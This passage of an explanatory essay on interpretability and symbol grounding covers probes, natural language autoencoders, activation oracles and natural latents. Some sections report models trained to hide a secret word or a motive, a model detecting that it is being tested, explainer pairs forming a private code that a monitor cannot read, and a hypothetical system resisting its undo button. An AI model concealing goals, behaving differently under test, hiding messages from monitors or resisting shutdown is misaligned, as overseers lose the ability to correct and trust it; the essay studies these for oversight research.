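| Kinds of function: one detector sees only the traffic light, the other only the road | 1 |
| Loss: training also penalises wrong answers about pedestrians | 4 |

In the third row, the number rises because nothing constrains the network's report for the missing scene. In 9 of the 36 cases, the network reports neither a pedestrian nor a red light, and the car doesn't stop. Separate detectors solve the problem completely here, but only because an engineer knew where in the picture to look for each thing. In the last row, the network reports pedestrians correctly, but when one is present it may miss a red light or report one that isn't there.

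The remedies that Marconato and colleagues review act on these four factors. Developers can edit the rules or train the network on several tasks at once. Training on the emergency rule as well would have the same effect as labelling the pedestrians, if the network recognises them in the same way in both situations. Other remedies are prototypes, contrastive learning and entropy maximisation. Entropy maximisation pushes the network to use all the concepts available to it, which would discourage a "pedestrian" detector that never fires but would not prevent a swap. Labelling the concepts directly works best but is expensive, and Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to find an effective remedy that avoids this expense.

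Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal a shortcut, and the names of the concepts make it easy to miss. Programmers who write a rule about "pedestrian" tend to assume that the symbol means pedestrian, as it would in a conventional program. If the car with swapped concepts stops for a child, its explanation will be that there was a red light. Even a formal proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true wouldn't show that it stops for pedestrians, because in this car the symbol stands for red lights.

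Unlike Putnam's reshuffled words, the swapped concepts are plainly wrong, as anyone can confirm by showing the network a pedestrian on an empty road and checking which concept it outputs. The ambiguity arose because the training data never used either concept alone.

### Measuring what a state tracks

That check treats interpretation as an empirical matter, as Stuart Armstrong's *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020) proposes to do for grounding in general. Armstrong asks what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts, rather than whether they are grounded. Suppose two people each estimate how many people are in a room. When only one of them is inside, the other can rely on that person's estimate, whichever of the two it is. A convincing humanoid robot in poor light could mislead either of them. Any claim about how well an estimate tracks the number of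 people therefore has to specify the situations it covers.

Under this proposal, a single internal state stands for something outside the system to the extent that it tracks that thing across a stated range of environments. In the refrigerator example, what the state stands for depends heavily on that range.

| Range of environments | What a reading of 5.0 reveals about the vials |
|---|---|
| Accurate sensor among the vials, door shut | They are close to 5 °C |
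| The same, but the sensor hangs in the air and people open the door | They may be several degrees colder for a few minutes |
| The sensor may read up to 4 °C too high | They are somewhere between 1 and 5 °C |
| Somebody may have moved the sensor to another refrigerator | Almost nothing |

In the first row, the reading tracks the vials, the air and the circuit's voltage equally well, so it could reasonably be interpreted as standing for any of them. Widening the range of conditions rules out some of these interpretations, starting with the ones people care about. In the last row, the reading still tracks the voltage perfectly, so a range that included every possible mishap would favour the least useful interpretation, that the reading is about the circuit. Somebody has to choose the range, and a clinic would presumably choose the conditions in which it intends to rely on the refrigerator.

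Like any test based on information alone, this one can't show that a consistently too high reading is wrong. Theories that appeal to a state's function address this problem.

Armstrong also acknowledges that an interpretation that tracks the world well is useful to an observer, but the agent itself may not use the state that way. Suppose someone feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer could treat the combination as a single state, "cold", and use it to predict the temperature, even though the person has no such concept.

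Armstrong also suggests measuring an interpretation by the length of the dictionary it needs. An encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, is useless to us, but a short bilingual text would let us read all of it. A dictionary that turned random marks into an encyclopaedia would have to be enormous, because it would have to contain all the knowledge itself. Putnam's rock is like the random marks. Its dictionary needs an entry for every minute, so it contains the whole run of the program, whereas the dictionary for the refrigerator's output needs only one line, saying that high voltage means "compressor on". But a short dictionary can still be wrong, since swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" doesn't make it any longer.

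### Answers that come out true

A similar problem may arise when developers train one network to answer questions about what another predicts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general difficulty of getting honest answers about things the questioner can't observe. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that part of the difficulty lies in interpretation.

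Suppose the only feedback in training comes from a human teacher's answers. A logician could treat those answers as a list of sentences, and the predicting network's internal states as the things the sentences might be about. Training is then a search for a dictionary from words to internal states that makes the sentences true. There may be many such dictionaries, including some that map "diamond" to the network's state for eggs. The larger the network is relative to the list, the more of these dictionaries there are likely to be.

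Logicians define precisely what it means for a sentence to be true under an interpretation, but the definition is easy to satisfy. Kurt Gödel proved that, in standard logic, any set of sentences that don't contradict one another has an interpretation that makes them all true. So the teacher's answers can be true under some interpretation and still be false about the world.

This could go wrong in the refrigerator example. Suppose the teacher sees only the display and answers "the vials are safe" whenever it shows between 2 and 8. On some days the sensor is faulty and the vials freeze. The predicting network has internal states for both the vials and the display. Training will favour a dictionary that connects "vials" with the display, because it makes all the teacher's answers true, while one that connects "vials" with the vials makes the answers false on the days the sensor is faulty.

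More questions would eliminate many accidental matches, since few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure. They wouldn't help with mistakes the teacher makes consistently. The argument also allows for a question-answerer that constructs a new interpretation for each answer, so that the teacher is always right. This is more speculative, because a network that could predict the teacher's answers would seem not to need an interpretation.

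The proposed remedy is to train the question-answerer on the judgements of experts who examine specified parts of the predicting network, and to follow each internal state from the time it first forms. The question-answerer would then have to use the network's structure, although it would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes. One could also apply Chalmers's requirement to the dictionary by changing the state for the vials' temperature, leaving the state for the display alone, and checking whether the answer about the vials changes. But this test requires someone to have already found the state that holds the vials' temperature.

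## Reading physical concepts out of a trained network

Unlike the refrigerator's program, a trained network comes with no written conversion formula. If its activations carry information about a temperature or a city's position, researchers have to find the conversion themselves, and their usual tool is a linear probe:

y = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the network, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and y is the probe's estimate. If the activations are 2, −1 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 1, and b is 0.5, the estimate is 5. The refrigerator's formula, T = (N − 500)/10, has the same form, with a single weight of 0.1 and b = −50.

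To fit a probe, researchers run the network on examples whose true values they know, record h each time, and choose the w and b that make the squared errors small. They leave the network itself unchanged. Then they score the probe on examples they held back, because a network may have thousands of activations at each place, and a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 4,000 random values perfectly while predicting nothing. The usual score is

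R² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

### Colours, cities and dates

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues tested whether models trained only on text represent words for similar-looking colours in similar ways. They compared the arrangement of the models' activations for colour words with the arrangement of the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

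In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of geography and history in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of places and people, and fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each name. Their data included 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. On places not used to fit them, the probes predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned "the basic ingredients of a world model", not just superficial statistics.

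*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested that conclusion by replacing the model's activations with static word vectors. These are lists of numbers that record which words tend to appear near which others, and no network processes the name. Probes on these vectors still predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. This makes sense because writers use much of the same vocabulary for neighbouring towns, and for people of the same era.

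Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, neither kind of probe ordered items well. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. These vectors matched one of the Llama-2 models on year of death and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates.

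Llama-2 may still have a map. Word associations contain information about geography, so a model could build a map from them. But a high probe score can't show that it has done so, because the associations alone would also produce a fairly high score.

### Speed, direction and impossible events

Word associations are less of a concern with networks that learn from video. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) simulated a ball moving with a known speed, direction and acceleration. They showed the videos to networks from the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 families, which learn by predicting hidden parts of a video, and fitted probes at every layer. The probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish ordinary videos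 from impossible ones, in which an object vanished or a cube turned into a cone. The accuracy of these probes rose from about 50%, which is chance, to between 85 and 95%, then fell again towards the output.

Other results from 2026 depend heavily on the kind of probe. According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), linear probes on V-JEPA models scored 43 to 48% on one physics benchmark. Small neural network probes scored 72 to 88%, and probes that could also combine information across time scored above 93%. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares two world models on a simulated block-pushing task. Linear probes recovered the block's angle more accurately from the older model, but small neural networks recovered it more accurately from the newer one, so which model holds better information about the angle depends on the probe.

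### Why a good probe is weak evidence

A powerful probe can compute a concept that the network itself doesn't represent. For example, a large enough probe trained on a camera's raw pixels could learn to read clocks, but this would not mean that the pixels already contained the time in a form that anything else could use. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because they compute only a weighted sum, so they can work out little on their own.

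Even a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of coordinates through 256 random wave functions and then through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. This happens because, with enough random combinations of the inputs, some weighted sum of those combinations comes close to almost any smooth quantity.

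They propose also running the prediction backwards, from the coordinates to the activations, and measuring how much of the variation in the activations the coordinates explain. The coordinates explained up to 99% of it in a wide trained network but only about 20% in the random one, although the ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both. Vision networks in real use fell in between. A low backward score doesn't prove that a network lacks the quantity, because the network may encode it faithfully along a curve. Joseph and colleagues found that directions of motion formed a circle in the activations, much like the sines and cosines that helped an image generator draw clocks.

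John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced another check, the control task, in 2019. Suppose a probe sorts words into nouns and verbs. In the control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label, so that "cup" is always A and "door" always B, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The new probe can do well only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well as the first probe, the first may also have memorised its labels.

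None of these checks shows whether the network uses the information, and it may not, just as a tree makes no use of the record of its age in its rings. The researcher supplies the weights w, and the network may contain nothing that computes w·h or anything like it. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) makes it a rule that a readout an auditor supplies only for an evaluation is part of the measuring instrument, not of the system.

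To find out whether a network uses an internal state, researchers have to change it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a component associated with Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Because changing the internal state changed the answer, the model must have been using it. The components came from a more readable network that imitated Haiku, but the changed answer came from Haiku itself.

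A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues mathematically that in an ideal model, a direction that works for probing also provides a way to steer. But in real video networks, Joseph and colleagues had to change dozens of dimensions together to control the direction of motion. A researcher who changed only one might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the motion information.

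| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples | The probe only memorised its training examples | Whether the probe did the work itself |
| Control task | The probe can learn arbitrary labels just as well | Whether the network computed the quantity or its input already contained it |
| Untrained network | Random features would do as well | Whether simple word associations would |
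| Static word vectors | Fixed word associations would do as well | Whether the network uses the quantity |
| Changing the activations | The network ignores the state | Exactly what the state stands for |

### Turning an activation into sentences

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no such list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to pass an activation through ordinary text and back. One round goes as follows:

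1. The original model, which stays fixed, processes some text, and the researchers record its activations h at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives h in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and computes a list of numbers, ĥ.
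4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

Neither copy is given the meaning of h. The score is again R², here the share of the activations' variation that the reconstructions explain.

The two copies need initial training, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise the features it guessed a model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

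The descriptions also became more informative as the score rose. A grader who saw only the descriptions could answer more questions about the text and the model's behaviour, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83 to 86%. In a harder test, an AI auditor had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had been trained further to conceal a secret word. It recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from those of the original model.

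The method seems most valuable for suggesting ideas that researchers probably wouldn't have thought to build a probe for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before "vodka", the only word in the prompt that might have hinted at it. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer.

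Descriptions can also suggest things that nobody can check directly. Anthropic found signs in the descriptions that Opus 4.6 registered a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. These signs generally became rarer when the researchers made prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state tracking artificial-sounding prompts would produce the same pattern without being a belief about tests.

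### Editing the description

The reconstructor makes a new kind of intervention possible, because researchers can edit the text and convert it back. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", and computed

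Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activations at that point. With a large enough multiple, the model ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

Another experiment avoids the objection that Δ simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Randomly changing the activations had less effect. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected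 the choice, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about the reward.

### False statements in the descriptions

Many statements in these descriptions are wrong. The description for the carrot rhyme included a quotation about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to a statement that recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

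The versions that Anthropic released for open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that, for all four models, the source text did not support or contradicted more than 75% of the statements in the descriptions. One source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. The descriptions were still informative enough that a reader given nothing else could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

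More training may not reduce the false statements. Their rate stayed roughly flat during training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall because deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, errors and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. All these figures concern statements about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Statements about the model's reasoning could be more or less reliable, and there is no transcript of that reasoning to compare them with.

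### Why accurate reconstruction can't fix what the words mean

Suppose the verbaliser writes "hot" wherever it should write "cold" and the reverse, and the reconstructor exchanges the words again before it computes ĥ. The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a person who reads the description will be wrong about every temperature. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this for any consistent relabelling σ. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, then

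(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

so no score that depends only on the round trip can detect the exchange. The car's swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" escaped detection in the same way.

Something similar can happen in practice. Zhang and Turner trained a pair on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but had Claude write false summaries for the initial training. After the joint training, the pair scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal pair, but only 0.7% of its statements were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal pair. The scores may be close partly because even the false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word matters a great deal for reconstruction.

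Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one statement at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. With the released Qwen version, it got worse for only about 2% of specific statements, though the true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Dingeto also trained pairs on simple invented texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. An independently trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording, so the pair had in effect developed a private code.

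Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or even related to the activation. They rely on the initial training in ordinary English and on a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to that style. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words. It isn't evidence against consistently swapped meanings, because if the verbaliser wrote "hot" where it should have written "cold", the French translation would say "chaud" and preserve the error.

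The rabbit experiment seems to me better evidence on that point. If "mouse" had stood for something else in the pair's code, writing it into the description should not have made the model rhyme with "mouse". But the experiment covers only a handful of words. Denamganaï found some sign of a private code in the released version for Gemma, an open model from Google, but not in the one for Qwen. The Qwen version's descriptions were just as useful to a reconstructor trained for Gemma.

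### Asking questions about an activation

Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the answers come from the prompt. For example, a user tells the assistant to include a quantum mechanics paradox in its next reply. The model being trained receives activations from the conversation that follows and a question about the assistant's behavior. It learns to give the answer the instruction implies.

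Activation oracles extend this approach. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples, which combined LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no classification tasks and with predicting the words before or after an activation. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for an eight-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. Jointly training a natural language autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took far more compute, about 576 processor-hours (16 processors for a day and a half).

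An oracle can answer a researcher's specific question, but it can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a rationale about memorable brand names. The natural language autoencoder gets no question, so a surprising theme in its description is less likely to echo what the researcher expected. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another difficulty. An oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that, which reveals no more about the model's processing than reading the text would.

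Denamganaï compared these methods on the same conversations. Using only the text a method produced, a language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in one or two details. On a scale where 0% means no better than with unrelated text and 100% means perfect, the model scored 12% with the autoencoder's descriptions for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma. It scored 19% with an oracle's answers, although the oracle had been asked only one general question, and 92 to 100% with the conversation itself. The descriptions worked much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they seem to preserve the topic but lose the details.

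Some questions, however, can't be answered from the conversation alone. In a further test, the prompt for a multiple-choice question contained a hint, and Denamganaï ran the model again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and the oracle's answers revealed little about its effect. But the probe had an advantage, because someone had already suspected the hint and collected labelled examples of its effect.

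## Whether human and machine concepts correspond

Probes, autoencoders and oracles all give their results in human terms, such as a latitude, a rabbit or a speed. Such a result can be right only if something in the network corresponds to the term. Giving a system instructions raises the same problem in reverse. "Keep the vaccines usable" has to be translated into a condition on something in the system's ontology, which may not include vaccines.

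John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, considers this the central difficulty in getting AI systems to do what people intend, a view he calls alignment as translation. Computing power and data keep getting cheaper. If that continued without limit, software would have a perfect model of the world down to the molecules and could predict almost anything in it. The main remaining problem would be telling it what people wanted. A list of molecular positions doesn't show which molecules make up a cat, or connect them with the vibrations in the air when someone says "cat".

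A real system would presumably model the world at several levels at once, as people do. Wentworth answers that the higher levels make translation easier only if they resemble ours, and we can't assume they do.

### Getting the first translation right

Having the system do the translating doesn't avoid the problem, because the request to translate also has to reach it in its own terms. Wentworth compares this to teaching English to Korean speakers who don't know that they are in a lesson. Pointing at trees and saying "tree" won't work until they have understood "please learn this language", and the teacher has to get that across without their help. Translating an instruction into the system's terms and back can't confirm that the translation is right, because the instruction would come back unchanged even if words had been consistently swapped. The natural language autoencoders have the same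 limitation.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a stricter test. If m is the machine's inference, h is the person's and τ is the translation, then for every input x

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

In other words, you reach the same conclusion whether you run the machine and translate its output, or translate its input and reason from there yourself. In the refrigerator, a count of 570 makes the program output 1, which translates as "compressor on". A person who translates 570 as 7 °C and knows the rule reaches the same conclusion. This is hard to test because it must hold for every input, and success on a sample doesn't guarantee success on the rest. Even a 10-by-10 picture made of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues show that the test becomes manageable if everything relevant passes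 through a small number of concepts and the translation preserves those concepts.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the first translation has to be right. Developers could give the system an undo button and make it act slowly. If they asked for a cure for cancer and it began a plan that would kill everyone, they could stop it, correct the translation and try again. Shah thought this would eliminate about 95% of the problems, and that people could then use the system to help design a better one. The early thermometer makers improved their instruments in a similar way.

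Wentworth replied that most of the risk lies in rare cases. A dictionary that is 95% accurate may confuse "What would you say to convey this?" with "What should I say to convey this?" The two requests usually lead to the same answer, so the confusion goes unnoticed until the answers differ. Trial and error provides data mostly on ordinary cases, and a 95% accurate system can't supply the missing information about rare ones. Each round of improvement might therefore achieve less than the one before, perhaps going from 95% to 96% and then to 96.5%. Shah agreed that this could happen, and said that expecting otherwise was an intuition without a good argument behind it.

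Shah and Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on how much rare cases matter. I think the comparison with thermometers supports Shah only for mistakes that people can notice and survive, because Regnault could always repeat a measurement. Shah acknowledged that an undo button might not be enough if the system tried to stop people from pressing it, and Wentworth pointed out that "reversible" is another human concept to translate.

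### When two models must share a variable

Since then, Wentworth has looked for conditions that guarantee that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each built a world model of the same surroundings. They make the same predictions but may use entirely different latent variables to do so. Consider two parts of what they observe, X₁ and X₂, such as the air in the left and right halves of a refrigerator that has been shut for hours. Alice's latent variable, A, is the temperature, and Bob's, B, is something else. The theorem has three conditions:

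1. **Agreement.** Both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
2. **Mediation.** Bob's latent accounts for everything that links the two parts, so once he knows B, learning X₁ tells him nothing more about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B).
3. **Redundancy.** Alice can work out her latent from either part alone: A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If all three hold, A is a function of B, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle compute the value of Alice's.

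To prove this when the conditions hold exactly, fix a value of B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, because each depends on only one of them. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and by agreement this is true in Bob's model as well as in Alice's. But two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. If each could be either 3 or 5, sometimes one would be 3 while the other was 5. So for each value of B there is only one possible value of A.

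Either half of the air in the refrigerator is enough to work out the temperature. If Bob's latents explain why the air on the left is informative about the air on the right, they determine the temperature, even if he thinks only about molecules and has no word for heat.

Wentworth and Lorell call Alice's latent natural if it meets both the redundancy condition and the mediation condition. Redundancy guarantees that the latent carries over to Bob, and no weaker condition would. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from it, and he can use X₂ in the same way. A latent that is a function of whatever Bob uses must therefore be a function of each part separately. Mediation ensures that Alice's latent determines everything else she could work out from either part alone. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the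 other, so they differ only in how they express the same information.

### A coin and two runs of a thousand flips

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two runs of 1,000 flips give 612 and 595 heads. The typical error in estimating the bias of a nearly fair coin from n flips is √(0.25/n), or about 0.016 for 1,000 flips. Either run therefore gives a good estimate of the bias, and redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly, because one run reveals nothing more about the other once the bias is known.

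Other latents for the same coin meet only one of the conditions.

| Latent | Makes the two runs independent | Recoverable from either run | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Nearly | Anyone who can explain the link between the runs has it, to within a small error |
| The bias and the result of the very first flip | Yes | No | Someone who tracks only the bias lacks part of it |
| Which side the coin favours | No | Nearly always | It carries over to others, but omits some of what the runs share |

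Wentworth and Lorell calculate the redundancy error for a latent like the one in the last row. They take the side that came up more often in the first run and ask how uncertain someone would be about it after seeing only the second. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Nearly all of it comes from coins so close to fair that the two runs may favour different sides. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first run's more frequent side, which is twice the redundancy error. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, well within that limit.

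Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how the data are divided. A coin's bias is a natural latent for two long runs of flips but not for two single flips, because a single flip gives almost no information about the bias. Similarly, temperature is a natural latent for two large volumes of air but not for two molecules.

### Which concepts the theorem may leave out

The argument assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, agree on how to divide up what they observe, and each have latents that account for the connection between the parts. If Bob knew only that the coin favoured heads, he would fail the last condition. After seeing 900 heads in the first run, he would expect more heads in the second run than he did before the first, so his latent leaves part of the connection unexplained. Nobody could work out the 60% figure from what he knows, either.

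The theorem guarantees that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it doesn't also provide that function, which might be too long for anyone to write down. Wentworth and Lorell say that the two agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words go with which latents. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth adds that the theory specifies what information has to pass from one place to another, but specifies much less about the form in which a system will store it or the laws that connect high-level variables.

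Many things that matter to people are not redundant in this sense. Suppose a vial freezes overnight and thaws before the clinic opens. It looks normal and the air around it is back at 5 °C, so the only evidence of the damage is in the vial itself. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a very different system to have a variable for this damage, even though it is what matters most to the nurse.

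Other concepts may not correspond because they depend on the minds that use them. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that love, humour and probably consciousness come naturally to people because of how human minds work, and may come less naturally to an AI. The commenter added that how people's values change as they learn and reflect also depends on human minds, so an AI might need to understand that process as well as people's present values.

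### Comparing image models with language models

Whether separately trained networks share variables is partly an empirical question. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and two colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, become more alike as they improve, because they are all modelling the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

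The activations of two networks are lists of different lengths in no common order, so nobody can compare them number by number. The 2024 experiment compared neighbours instead, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, an image model finds the ten other pictures whose activations are most similar. A language model that reads only the captions finds the ten most similar captions. The score for that picture is

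s = (neighbours that appear on both lists) / k

where k is the length of each list, here 10. If two of the ten pictures belong to captions on the other list, the score is 0.2. Averaged over all the pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. The experiment found that language models that were better at predicting text also tended to score higher with image models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more pictures to choose from. With 1,024 pictures, the image model DINOv2 and a small language model scored 0.135, so on average they shared between one and two neighbours in ten. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly enlarged collections, so collection size alone can't explain the fall.

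The reason seems to be that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, while ten out of 15 million are fewer than one in a million. The models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. When few pictures are available, both models match a photograph of a car with other cars because there is nothing closer. When there are millions, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both matches are reasonable. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the neighbour lists to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same however large the collection was.

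Poor captions could produce the same result, since a caption can't match a detail it doesn't mention. Koepke and colleagues tested this on another set of pictures by having an AI model write longer descriptions. Agreement improved, but it stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the distances between all pairs of pictures, agreement between image and language models reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two image models.

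Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend for better language models to match image models more closely had levelled off among recent models, at least when language models were ranked by knowledge and reasoning tests. But Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its match with an image model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people for the purpose. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the improvement came mainly from how clean and informative the captions were.

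With good captions, the neighbour score rose above 0.3, higher than the score for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. Since Herbst and colleagues compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, their result concerns broad categories and doesn't contradict the finding that agreement on details is weak.

In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) treats the choice of caption as measurement noise. Five people who describe the same photograph mention different things, and a language model's activations reflect both the scene and the chosen words. With only one caption per scene, a language model can therefore match an image model poorly even if the two represent the scenes similarly. Kutlu used video clips with 20 captions each to estimate how well the models would match if the noise averaged out. He measured the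 match with linear CKA, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two models' activations vary across the same scenes. For 11 of the 16 language models, the match with the image model DINOv2 was between 0.10 and 0.27 with single captions and between 0.44 and 0.56 after correcting for caption noise.

The correction also changed the ranking. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters did better than all three language models with about seven billion, mostly because its activations changed less between captions of the same clip. After correction, it fell behind two of them. On photographs, the corrected match between DINOv2 and the large language models was only about 0.06 below DINOv2's match with the closest image model from another family. However, CKA gives most weight to broad structure, and Kutlu says the paper is about how to measure convergence, not whether it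 happens.

### A theorem about two views of one scene

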